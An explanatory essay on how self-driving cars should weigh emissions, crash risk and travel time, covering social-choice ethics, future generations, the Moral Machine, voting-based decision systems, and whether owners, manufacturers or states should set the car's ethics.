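Even with these changes, adding the harms into a single sum would sometimes give a disturbing answer. If stopping for a pedestrian reduced her risk by 5 in a billion but caused climate harm equivalent to a risk of 6 in a billion, the car would keep going. One could defend this as the choice with the least total harm, since the people harmed by emissions are as real as the pedestrian.

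But there are much better ways to save 25 grams of carbon dioxide. Choosing the slower speed on the earlier motorway trip saves as much as avoiding 80 such stops. It makes the passenger's trip eight minutes longer but doesn't make a pedestrian less safe. A team should therefore set the maximum crash risk first, then look for emissions savings in the car's cruising speed.

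## Deciding whose values count and combining them

Geisslinger and colleagues want the weights in their crash-risk planner to come from a consensus among all road users. Writers on machine ethics often propose, similarly, that a machine should act on the combined ethical views of society. Baum calls this social choice ethics.

He considers three reasons for wanting this: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, designers may prefer to leave ethics to somebody else, and a large crowd may judge better than a single designer. Deciding what counts as "better" requires a standard, which the crowd can't supply without circular reasoning, so the team needs some ethical view of its own before it asks anyone.

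Designers can't avoid ethical decisions by deferring to society, because society has no single combined view for a car to follow. They first have to decide who has standing (whose ethical views count), how to measure those views, and how to aggregate them into one rule. They can't leave this to the software, because somebody has to program how the software would decide. Baum compares the problem to women's suffrage, which women first gained in the United States and elsewhere because men voted for it. A society can vote on who gets to vote, but somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote.

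### Who gets a say

If a car learns how fast to drive from its occupants, only their values count, even though other people bear nearly all the harm from its emissions. The team could also include people who live near the road, then people in hotter countries, then people who will be alive in 2090. Each added group bears some of the harm and saves no time, so the team's choice of which groups to include may by itself determine the speed.

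Baum mentions excluding people who would teach cars to drive dangerously. Even an exclusion that looks this easy to defend requires somebody to define who those people are, and ideas about who is unfit to take part have changed a great deal over time. Excluding children is harder to defend. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and Baum thinks leaving them out may not matter much if their parents have a say. Relying on parents is less reassuring for a climate rule than for most others, since a five-year-old will probably live with the warming for decades longer than her parents.

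A decision can take people's interests into account without giving them a say. A limit on crash risk protects a seven-year-old at a pedestrian crossing, although nobody asks her how cars should drive. Similarly, a team can include harm to future people in the social cost of carbon without giving them a say. But present-day people decide how much that harm counts, for example by choosing a pure time preference rate of 1 per cent.

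### Speaking for people not yet born

Baum expects future people to get little consideration unless designers give them standing at the outset, because studies typically find that people value future events less than present ones. Nobody can survey or observe people who don't exist yet, so someone alive now would have to act as their proxy.

A proxy for someone born in 2090 has to guess what she would want, because unlike an absent friend, she cannot tell the proxy or complain afterwards. It is fairly safe to guess that, other things being equal, she will want less exposure to dangerous heat. It is much harder to guess how much travel time she would ask people today to give up to reduce that heat, especially if she is far richer than they are. Two honest proxies could disagree about this for the same reasons that economists disagree about discounting.

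The number of future people is also a problem. If the world's population stays at 8 billion and people live for 80 years on average, about 100 million people will be born each year, or a trillion over the next 10,000 years. With one vote each, they would outnumber the living by 125 to 1, and the ratio could grow much larger, since Baum notes that the Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years. Whoever voted on their behalf would decide alone, regardless of how living people voted.

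The team could reserve a fixed share of the votes for future people, but it would have no clear reason to choose a fifth over a third. It could instead weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. For cruising speed, that comes close to adding up everyone's gains and losses, as the social cost of carbon already does, and it raises the same dispute about how much to count later losses.

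Future people could also be represented by a guardian who can object but not vote. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review the work of public bodies and make recommendations but can't overrule them. A guardian for a robotaxi fleet might be able to make the company publish and defend the carbon price implied by its cruising speed. This is probably the most workable arrangement because it doesn't depend on counting future people, though the company could still ignore the guardian's advice.

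### What people do and what they say

To show why measurement matters, Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. If the car records how she drives, it will learn to go fast. If it asks her how she thinks she should drive, it will learn to save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and a designer could claim that either one finds her true view. The designer could pick the method that gives the better result, but would then have to know which speed is better, which is the question the designer hoped to avoid.

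The environmentalist can drive fast and vote for a rule that slows cars down without being a hypocrite. If she alone slows from 130 km/h to 110 on the earlier motorway trip, she loses 8.4 minutes and saves 3.2 kg of carbon dioxide. If a rule slows a million petrol cars, she loses the same 8.4 minutes, but the fleet saves about 320,000 tonnes a year.

A questionnaire about the rule is therefore more relevant to a fleet-wide setting than a record of her driving. But answering has no consequences for respondents, so they may choose 110 because it sounds responsible. They would probably take more care if they knew the result would set the speed of their own cars.

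Baum cites a 2002 review by Frederick and colleagues of 41 studies of how people value the future, in which discount rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. At −6 per cent a year, $1,000 of harm in 50 years counts as about $22,000 today, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. Some of the variation comes from what the studies asked about, such as money or health, but Baum thinks much of it comes from how they measured people's preferences. Few teams would adopt either extreme, but even a small effect of wording could change the car's speed. Germany's two carbon values differ by only one percentage point of pure time preference, and that was enough to change it.

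Some writers would prefer to measure what people would think after careful reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the conclusion that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Designers would also have to choose between solitary reflection and group discussion, which can lead to groupthink. For cruising speed, it would help to take the more modest step of telling people how much time, carbon and crash risk each speed involves before asking them to choose.

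### Combining three people's views

Even if a team knows exactly what everyone thinks, those views may not determine a decision. Suppose three people are choosing among three options, which are to have all cars cruise at 110 km/h, to have all cars cruise at 130 km/h, or to let each passenger choose.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who wants all cars to go at the same speed | 110 | 130 | Passenger chooses |
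| Commuter in a hurry | 130 | Passenger chooses | 110 |
| Libertarian who worries about the climate | Passenger chooses | 110 | 130 |

By two votes to one, the group prefers 110 to 130, 130 to passenger choice, and passenger choice to 110. Baum uses this kind of cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, to show that combining views isn't straightforward. If the team votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the result.

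The cycle can't arise if every option is a speed and everyone likes a speed less the further it is from their favourite. Majority voting then selects the middle person's favourite. The team could instead take an average, but it would have to decide whether to average the prices people put on carbon or the speeds those prices lead to. Suppose three people value a tonne of carbon dioxide at $0, $260 and $1,150. By the earlier calculation, and ignoring speed limits, the petrol car's cheapest speeds at those prices are 154, 131 and 101 km/h.

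| Method | Resulting speed |
|---|---|
| Take the middle person's view | 131 km/h |
| Average the three speeds | 129 km/h |
| Average the three carbon prices, giving $470 | 120 km/h |

Averaging also lets people gain by exaggerating. If the third person claims to want a carbon price of $3,190, the average rises to $1,150 and the car drives at exactly the speed she wanted. Exaggerating wouldn't change the middle value, because her honest answer is already above it. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) reports that very few rules stop people from gaining by lying or by voting several times when their preferences can take any form. Choosing a point on a single scale, such as a cruising speed, is a much easier case, and a team doing so has a good reason to use the middle value.

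The team could also ask how strongly people feel, but some people refuse to trade a value for anything else. Baum imagines one person who thinks excessive pollution should be absolutely forbidden and another who thinks everyone has an absolute right to drive as they like. If software measured the strength of these views, both might come out infinite and opposed. Capping them would let the software reach a decision but misrepresent what both people believe. In a planner, the two views would be hard limits that no speed could satisfy at once, and somebody would have to decide which one to override.

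A fleet that adjusts its speed after every ride also has an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it. A passenger who rides ten times a week has ten times as much influence as one who rides once. Baum points to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it. A vocal minority taught it to be obscene, although many others objected.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers launched in June 2016, is the best-known attempt to find out how the public wants autonomous vehicles to behave. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

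In each dilemma, a car's brakes had failed and it was about to kill one of two groups. The user clicked on the outcome they preferred. A session had 13 dilemmas, one random and two for each of six factors: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because the software varied these details at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

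The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, or roughly three times in four compared with one in four. They showed weaker preferences for women over men, fit people over overweight people, and people of high status over people of low status. Nearly half a million users also answered questions about themselves, and dividing them by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion never produced two groups with opposite preferences.

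Countries varied more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than the other two. The Southern cluster, made up of Latin America, France and some places with French ties, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women and fit people. People in countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and people in more unequal countries gave more priority to those of high status.

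The users were volunteers, so they may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues accept this and say policymakers shouldn't treat the results as the final word. But they argue that representative samples from so many countries would be nearly impossible to collect, and that the results fit known cultural differences. They also think their users resemble the people most likely to adopt driverless cars early. That resemblance is partly a weakness, because the rule affects everyone and early adopters will mostly be inside the cars.

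The website also made users choose which group would die. A user could ignore personal traits by following a simple rule, such as always staying on course, but couldn't say directly that the car should treat both groups equally. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered that option in a 2020 follow-up, participants largely preferred it. At least some of the Moral Machine's results may therefore reflect the options it gave users.

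Even a perfectly measured preference can be a bad basis for a rule. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues argue that governments should know what the public thinks, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find unacceptable. They don't claim that governments must follow public opinion.

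There is good reason to consult people about a car's ethical rules, but not to copy their preferences. If people in unequal countries are more willing to save an executive than a homeless person, a car that learned from them would add to the inequality.

The Moral Machine is little help in setting rules for ordinary driving. Its users knew for certain who would die in each scenario, and none of its questions covered cruising speed, following distance or emissions.

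### A voting system built from 1.3 million people's answers

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 of the website's users to build software that makes the choice itself. They intend the software only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

The software first learns a set of weights for each person. It describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many elderly women die and whether the victims are passengers. The chance that a person prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

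**P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)**

Here *β* is the person's set of weights. *β·x* is a weighted sum, like a cost function, but a higher score is better. The function *Φ* turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives 84 per cent. The software searches for the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely.

The system then averages everyone's weights into one set. In an emergency, the car would use these average weights to score the available outcomes and choose the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this outcome would also be a winner under many common voting rules applied to the averaged model. One such rule is the Borda count, which gives an option a point for every option a voter ranks below it.

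This seems to answer part of Baum's argument, since it no longer matters which of those voting rules the designers choose. But averaging the weights is already a way of combining people's views. It gives each option a single score, and scores can't form a cycle even if the voters' preferences do.

The researchers tested the averaging by comparing its choices with those of a Borda count that used the separate models of individual voters. In 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. So averaging changes few decisions, but the test doesn't show whether the individual models match real people, because the researchers didn't know what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in the new cases.

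The individual models may be unreliable. Each person gave about 14 answers on average, fewer than the 23 weights, so many different sets of weights would usually fit one person's answers. The researchers ran tests with 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 30 answers from each voter, the software made the right group decision 84.3 per cent of the time when outcomes had 10 features, and 74.6 per cent when outcomes had 20.

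Noothigattu and colleagues reply that much of the error should cancel out across many voters. Their tests partly support this, since doubling the number of simulated voters raised the 84.3 per cent figure to 89.3 per cent. But errors that all voters share, such as those caused by a forced choice, won't cancel out.

They also acknowledge that people may object to software that uses sex and profession to decide who lives. The same method would be much less objectionable for setting cruising speed. A team could ask people to compare trips that differ in travel time, emissions and crash risk, and work out a carbon price from the average weights people give these factors.

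Combining people's values might work better with a small, well-informed group than with a million casual website visitors. In a related project for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared ways of allocating donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy.

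### Manipulating society's values

People who care about the result may try to influence the process. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) calls it manipulation whenever someone's actions shift society's combined values in the direction they want. In his most extreme example, someone kills everybody who holds rival views, so a machine that follows the values of everyone currently alive would adopt the killer's values.

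A carmaker that wanted a faster default speed could use much milder methods. It could survey only its own customers, or ask people whether their car should "waste time" on an empty road. It could also group the answers to suit itself. Suppose five out of nine people prefer 110 km/h and four prefer 130. If the company puts three supporters of 110 in one region, and one supporter of 110 with two of 130 in each of the other two, 130 wins in two of the three regions. An environmental group could use the same methods to get a slower speed.

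Some influence is harmless or even good. Teaching people about climate change may alter their views, and Baum's definition of manipulation includes ethics education. He argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to distinguish good influence from bad. They can't take that standard from society's combined values, because the influence changes those values. This is mostly a warning about future designs, since he says few such systems are in use and most of those are for research.

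A team can prevent some of the cruder ways of skewing the results by publishing its questions, sample and counting rule before anyone answers. A loaded question, for example, is easier to challenge before the results are known.

### What a fair procedure can contribute

Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) and Marija Slavkovik make a related argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025). They distinguish moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a decision, from social aggregation, which combines different people's views. Adding up delay, crash risk and energy use in a cost function is moral aggregation, while voting is social aggregation. Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation can't replace moral aggregation and only moves it, often to where it is harder to see. If people vote on a cruising speed, for example, each voter has to weigh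 time against carbon privately.

It therefore matters whether a team asks people about the considerations or the final decision. Suppose three people agree that cars should slow down only if the climate harm is serious and the delay is acceptable.

| | Is the harm serious? | Is the delay acceptable? | Should cars slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
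| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The team will slow the cars down if it asks about harm and delay and then applies the agreed rule, but not if it asks about the decision directly.

Seth Baum is right that designers can't avoid ethical choices by consulting society, because every procedure for doing so needs starting rules that it can't supply itself. He is less convincing when he argues that this strengthens the case for programming in an ethical view directly. A designer who does that has also decided that only her own values count. Baum concedes that consulting people can reduce how far designers impose their own views, which is a considerable advantage, especially if designers commit to a method before they know its result.

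A team can also try several reasonable methods and see where they agree. In the carbon-price example, the three methods gave speeds of 131, 129 and 120 km/h. All three are below 154 km/h, the speed chosen when climate effects are ignored, so the team could rule out 154 without first settling which method is best. The three results differ by only 11 km/h. If including cyclists or people in other countries changed the result by much more than that, the team would need to publicly defend its decision about whose values count.

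Testing several methods won't protect future people if every method leaves them out. The team can tell everyone it consults how much harm each speed is likely to do to future people, and it can set a limit on the fleet's emissions that survey results can't raise. The designers would be making an ethical choice by setting this limit, but they could state it openly and give their reasons.

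## Choosing between owner, manufacturer and state

Even if a company consults everyone its cars affect and combines their answers fairly, it may still have no right to impose the result on its customers. Somebody with authority has to adopt the rule. That could be the car's owner or passenger, its manufacturer, or the state. A personal ethics setting lets each owner or passenger choose the rule for their own car, while a mandatory ethics setting applies one rule to every car.

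In 2017 Dominic Martin compared four possible deciders for intelligent machines in general: their makers, their users, society acting collectively, and other machines built for the job. He found shortcomings in all four and concluded that different machines and decisions call for different approaches. Handing the decision to another machine mostly gives it back to whoever built that machine. That leaves makers, users and society, and because a car makes so many kinds of decision, each of the three may deserve a say in some of them.

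### The owner's claim

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar argues that owners should decide. He imagines a car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in the road. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar thinks this question has no right answer that a designer could apply to everyone, and that for the passenger it is an end-of-life decision. Doctors leave such decisions to the patient, who may refuse chemotherapy or resuscitation. He concludes that a designer who fixes the answer in advance treats the passenger paternalistically, and that knowing how to program a car doesn't give anyone the authority to make that decision for the passenger.

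Millar thinks designers should ask owners for explicit consent only when a matter is serious enough, much as doctors do, rather than question them about every possible crash. In a later article for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), he recommended informed consent as a tool for designers but admitted that he had not yet shown how to use it in practice. He also would not allow every preference. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he thinks it would be absurd to let someone run a program that swerves only to avoid males.

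The medical comparison supports an owner's right to accept extra risk, but not a right to pass risk on to other people. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, whereas a passenger in the tunnel case who tells the car to keep going chooses the child's death. Millar's other example, a very old driver who would always give up her life for a child, does resemble the patient.

Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that taking a choice away from someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs. She also describes a better argument for letting owners choose, which is that a state or company can stay neutral between reasonable moral views by letting each person act on their own view. But it can also stay neutral by finding a rule that people with different views could all accept.

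The choice of cruising speed can be divided in the same way as the tunnel case, by who bears the consequences. An owner who slows down mainly gives up her own time, but speeding up increases the danger to people on the road and adds to warming that affects people far from it.

In a poll reported in The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need ‘adjustable ethics’ set by owners*, 44 per cent wanted the user to decide how a car behaves in an emergency. About as many wanted somebody else to decide, with 33 per cent preferring lawmakers and 12 per cent the carmaker.

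### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a possible owner's setting. The knob has an altruistic mode, which puts other people first, an egoistic mode, which puts the passenger first, and an impartial mode in between. In a version for uncertain outcomes, the knob turns smoothly and sets two weights that add up to 1, one for the passenger's life and one for anyone else's. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that death and takes the path with the lower result.

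Suppose an owner sets the weights at 0.6 for herself and 0.4 for others. Swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing her, and going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70 per cent, the weighted risk of going straight would fall to 0.28 and the car would go straight, although a car that weighted both people equally would still swerve.

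The table shows how much the car will endanger its passenger, at different settings, to save one pedestrian from certain death.

| Weight on the passenger's life | Highest chance of killing the passenger that the car accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

Contissa and colleagues think the knob could solve a legal problem with the defence of necessity. In many legal systems, this defence may excuse a driver who saves himself at others' expense in a danger he didn't create. It may not cover a programmer, who is in no danger herself, but it might cover a passenger who set the knob beforehand, because he is in danger when the car acts. He could still owe compensation. They expect that insurers would charge more for egoistic settings.

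Lin (2014) thinks adjustable settings are a bad way for a manufacturer to escape responsibility. A victim could still sue the company for writing a program that made her a target, and for letting a customer run it when someone like her would predictably be hurt. If the company did escape, the customer would carry the blame alone, and probably more of it than an ordinary driver would. An owner who picked the egoistic setting in advance meant other people to be hit first, unlike a driver who reacts in surprise. Lin compares this difference to the one between murder and manslaughter.

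Lin's objection also applies to the climate, where no victim is likely to sue. If a company offers a fast mode, it has designed the extra emissions into the car, whoever turns the mode on. A higher insurance premium would discourage some owners, but rich ones could pay it, so it wouldn't protect outsiders much either.

Contissa and colleagues accept part of this. They say each legal system would have to decide how much selfishness to allow, and a manufacturer whose knob allowed more would be liable along with the passenger. Owners would then choose only within a limit set by the state, which is much easier to defend.

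### The manufacturer's claim

Manufacturers know the most about what a setting does. A one-second following gap may be safe for a car with quick brakes and good radar but reckless for another model, and a legislature can't easily tell which cars can handle it. Manufacturers can also correct mistakes quickly. Waymo installed its first school-bus fix across the fleet in less than two weeks. A company that has to pay for crashes also has a financial reason to prevent them.

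However, liability protects only victims who can sue. A pedestrian can name the company whose car hit her, but the family of somebody who dies in a heatwave in 2080 can't show that the company's fleet caused the death. Liability therefore gives the company no reason to cut carbon emissions.

Customers put the opposite pressure on the company, because they pay for the car and want to arrive sooner. Contissa and colleagues expect that makers who choose a fixed setting will favour passengers for this reason. A robotaxi company has some reason to drive slower, because it pays for its own fuel. But by the earlier calculation for the petrol car, driving faster on the motorway is still profitable whenever an hour of the car's time is worth more than about $9 to the company.

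A manufacturer that slowed its cars on its own might lose buyers to a rival with faster cars. Carmakers could agree on a common standard, but Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who wrote the best-known defence of a mandatory setting, doubt they would. The companies are spread across the world, and an agreement their customers dislike would be especially hard to reach.

### The state's claim

A state can bind every manufacturer at once, and it is accountable to pedestrians and cyclists as well as car buyers. A uniform rule also makes cars easier to predict. Thoma mentions that a coordinated driving style might prevent traffic jams.

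States already restrict how people travel when the danger falls on others. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey compare driving an ordinary car, once safer autonomous ones are available, to driving drunk, and a ban on selling ordinary cars to compulsory vaccination. Their argument rests on the principle that if two ways of doing something are equally available, similarly effective and similar in cost (including inconvenience), people must not use the one that puts others at significantly higher risk.

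By that principle, a state could require smooth driving at traffic lights, which saves energy without lengthening the trip. The principle doesn't settle the motorway case, where the slower speed adds eight minutes. There the state would need to show that preventing the harm justifies the delay.

Thoma adds that how risk should be treated can depend on who is choosing. Suppose one option will certainly kill one person, and another has a 40 per cent chance of killing two and otherwise kills nobody. A driver facing this choice once might reasonably refuse to gamble on two deaths. A regulator whose rule will apply a thousand times can expect about 800 deaths from the gamble and 1,000 from the certain option, and would have trouble justifying the extra 200. Thoma thinks only a risk-neutral rule is reasonable from the regulator's viewpoint.

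Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that a state with such a rule would take life-and-death decisions away from individuals and sacrifice some people as a mere means of saving others. He doesn't think a referendum would help, because a majority can be wrong about ethics. He is just as critical of personal settings, which he expects to be mostly selfish. He proposes that cars should have no rule for choosing one life over another. That may work for rare dilemmas, but it isn't an option for cruising speed or following distance, because a moving car always has some value for both.

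The more practical worries are that states act slowly and change their policies. If the petrol car's planner had used the US government's carbon price, the car's cheapest cruising speed would have changed with each administration. With one passenger and no speed limit, it would have been about 150 km/h at the Obama administration's $42 a tonne, 154 km/h at the first Trump administration's $5, 136 km/h at the Biden administration's $190, and 154 km/h again once the second Trump administration stopped counting the harm from emissions. A carmaker can't plan a fleet around a price that changes this much, and anyone who wants steady protection for the climate can't rely on it.

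States also share some of the manufacturer's bias. They answer to their current voters, but people abroad and people not yet born bear most of the harm from the country's car emissions.

### Selfish settings as a prisoner's dilemma

Gogoll and Müller argue that a mandatory ethics setting is in everyone's own interest. They use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet everyone is worse off when all act selfishly than when no one does.

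Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises an example in which three people travel in two cars, each person is equally likely to be in either car, and a crash is about to kill everyone in one of them. If both cars minimise deaths, only the person travelling alone dies. If each car protects its own occupants, the people in whichever car controls the outcome survive. Half the time that car carries one person and two people die, so the average is 1.5 deaths.

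The same assumptions give the chance that one of the three, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna, will die. The figures below are also based on the assumptions that each car is equally likely to control the outcome and that any car Johanna is in follows her setting.

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna's car protects its occupants | 17% | 50% |

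In the bottom left cell, for example, Johanna dies only if she is alone (probability one third) and the other car controls the outcome (probability one half). Whichever column she is in, the selfish setting cuts her risk of death by about 17 percentage points. Everyone else can make the same calculation, so they all choose the selfish setting, and each has a 50 per cent chance of dying instead of 33 per cent.

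No individual can fix this by being generous, because a generous person among selfish ones has the worst odds in the table. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the government to impose an industry standard directly on manufacturers. Bracanović quotes their proposed standard as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

The argument depends on Johanna not knowing which car she will be in. If she always travels alone and the other car always has two people in it, she is certain to die when every car minimises deaths but has a 50 per cent chance of dying when every car is selfish, so she would do better to vote against the standard. Somebody who always shares a car would gain even more from the standard than the table shows. Gogoll and Müller note that their rule might encourage people to share cars for safety, but they think it highly unlikely that anyone would pay strangers to ride along.

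Pedestrians are a bigger difficulty. Someone who never uses a car gains nothing from a selfish setting and can only be harmed by other people's. She has good reason to want the mandatory rule, but she gives up nothing in exchange for it. The case for protecting her rests on what drivers owe to people they endanger, and it would hold even if the rule made drivers worse off.

### The same game with cruising speed

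Thoma suggests that emissions from autonomous cars may be a more important problem of this kind, and that mandatory fuel-efficient programming could solve it. The earlier motorway figures can be used to test this.

In this example, a million owners each drive a petrol car alone for 10,000 km a year on clear motorways. If time is worth $20 an hour, slowing from 130 to 110 km/h costs each owner about $156 a year after the fuel saving. It also avoids 0.318 tonnes of carbon dioxide per owner, worth about $366 at the German value that counts all generations equally. The first case assumes that the owners bear all the harm from their own emissions, in equal shares. The table shows how much better or worse off one owner is than if everyone drove fast.

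| | Other owners drive at 110 | Other owners drive at 130 |
|---|---|---|
| This owner drives at 110 | $210 better off | $156 worse off |
| This owner drives at 130 | $366 better off | No change |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each owner gains $156 by driving fast, whatever the others do, but each would be $210 better off if a rule slowed everyone down. The dilemma arises only when the carbon value is high. At EPA's central value of $260 a tonne, slowing everyone down would save each owner only $83 of harm, so owners would be better off if they all drove fast.

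In reality, the harm also falls on people other than the owners. If it fell evenly on the 8 billion people alive now, each owner would still lose $156 when all one million slowed down, and would get back about five cents. Owners would still lose money if more drivers joined the agreement. The world has about 1.5 billion cars. Even if every owner joined and drove the same distance, they would make up less than a fifth of the people affected and recover about $70 each. The real figure would be lower, because much of the benefit would go to people who aren't born yet.

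So the analogy is weak for the climate, because drivers who save time mainly harm people outside the game, who have nothing to bargain with, rather than themselves. A government can still have good reason to intervene, since preventing harm to others is one of its ordinary jobs. But it can't truthfully tell drivers that the rule will leave them better off, as it could with Gogoll and Müller's standard, and it should expect more resistance.

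### What people say they would buy

In 2015, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan used six online surveys of 1,928 Americans to investigate whether people would accept a mandatory setting. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their 2016 paper with explanatory notes.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval of the sacrifice depended on how many pedestrians it would save, and in the second survey only 23 per cent approved when it would save just one. In the third, participants imagined a family member in the car with them. They still leaned towards sacrifice as the moral choice, but their median likelihood of buying, on a 100-point scale, was 19 for the car that would sacrifice them and 50 for the one that would protect them.

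In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among programs. The self-sacrificing car got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this the classic sign of a social dilemma.

The participants didn't want a law, which would be the usual solution. Average agreement with enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

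A hypothetical example shows why the warning deserves attention. Suppose that universal use of autonomous cars would prevent 30,000 deaths a year in the United States, and that an impartial crash rule would prevent another 100 a year. If the rule delayed universal use by one year, it would take 300 years to save as many lives as were lost during the delay.

Nobody knows whether it would cause any delay, though. The participants were paid 25 cents each to answer questions about cars they had never ridden in, and Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes may change. Waymo's passengers already ride in cars whose driving style the company sets. Bhargava and Berkey also point out that if autonomous cars are generally safer than ordinary ones, even a completely impartial one puts its occupants at less risk than driving themselves would.

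Later studies suggest that the conflict is real but less severe than the purchase figures imply. In German experiments, people's preferred action depended on whether they were assigned the viewpoint of a passenger or a pedestrian, but a majority in either role wanted the car to save several other people at the cost of their own life. Krügel and Uhl showed a representative sample of Germans ordinary traffic situations in which the car's position shifted risk between people, instead of asking who should die. Participants would take on some risk for others, so Krügel and Uhl think the social dilemma may shrink when the choice is about risk. If they are right, a government would do better to propose a maximum risk to cyclists than a law about sacrificing passengers.

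None of the six American surveys included questions about speed or emissions. People might accept a slower car more readily than one that could kill them, or they might resist it more because they would notice the delay on every trip.

### Fuel taxes or driving rules

An owner, a manufacturer or a state could put a carbon price into the planner, as in the earlier examples. It may be better to leave climate out of the driving rule and put the carbon price on fuel.

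A tax affects decisions that a speed setting does not, such as whether to make the trip, how far away to live and which car to buy. It also applies to human drivers and lets people respond according to how much they mind the delay. For example, two passengers are making the 100 km motorway trip in separate petrol cars. One is happy to read and values her time at $14 an hour, while the other is in a hurry and values hers at $28.20. At $260 a tonne, slowing down would produce a net gain of 11 cents for the first and a net loss of $1.87 for the second. A tax at that rate would slow only the first car, whereas a speed rule would slow both, for a combined net loss of $1.76.

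That comparison treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, so it favours people with high incomes, whose time is valued more highly. A speed limit adds the same number of minutes to a trip whether the driver is rich or poor, which many people will think fairer. Speed limits also reduce crash deaths, and an autonomous car can obey them without police enforcement. But a limit is a crude way to cut carbon emissions, because it can't adjust to the number of passengers or the local grid and does nothing to discourage needless braking.

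Standards for a manufacturer's whole fleet reward software that drives gently only if the official test measures the effect. If the standard is an average, savings from this software may also let the company sell more heavy cars and still meet it.

On balance, a tax on fuel and power-station emissions is the best way to deal with climate effects, where a government is willing to set it close to the cost of the actual harm. Many governments aren't, and a company or regulator that knows this can't use the tax to justify doing nothing.

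### Counting carbon only once

If fuel already carries a carbon price, the planner must not add that price again. The $1.50 fuel weight used earlier includes $0.60 for carbon, at $260 a tonne, and gives a cheapest speed of 131 km/h. If the government then introduces a carbon tax of $0.60 a litre, and the planner uses the new pump price of $1.50 but keeps its own carbon term, the weight becomes $2.10. The cheapest speed then falls to about 118 km/h, as if carbon were worth $520 a tonne.

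The planner should add only what the tax leaves out:

**fuel weight = price paid + (chosen carbon value − carbon price already paid) × 0.0023**

With a tax of $100 a tonne and a chosen value of $260, the price paid is $1.13 and the planner adds $0.37, which brings the weight back to $1.50. If the tax exceeds the chosen value, the planner adds nothing.

Ordinary fuel duty complicates this. A duty of $0.60 a litre discourages fuel use as much as a carbon tax of $260 a tonne, but governments also use fuel duty to pay for roads and to charge drivers for congestion and crashes. Somebody has to decide how much of the duty counts as a payment for carbon. A company has an interest in counting all of it, because it will then conclude that it owes nothing more for its emissions.

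If power stations need emission permits and the number of permits is capped, an electric car that uses less electricity frees permits for other polluters, so total emissions may hardly change while the cap holds. The carbon term for electricity should then be close to zero, even if permits are cheap, and people who want more climate protection should press for a lower cap.

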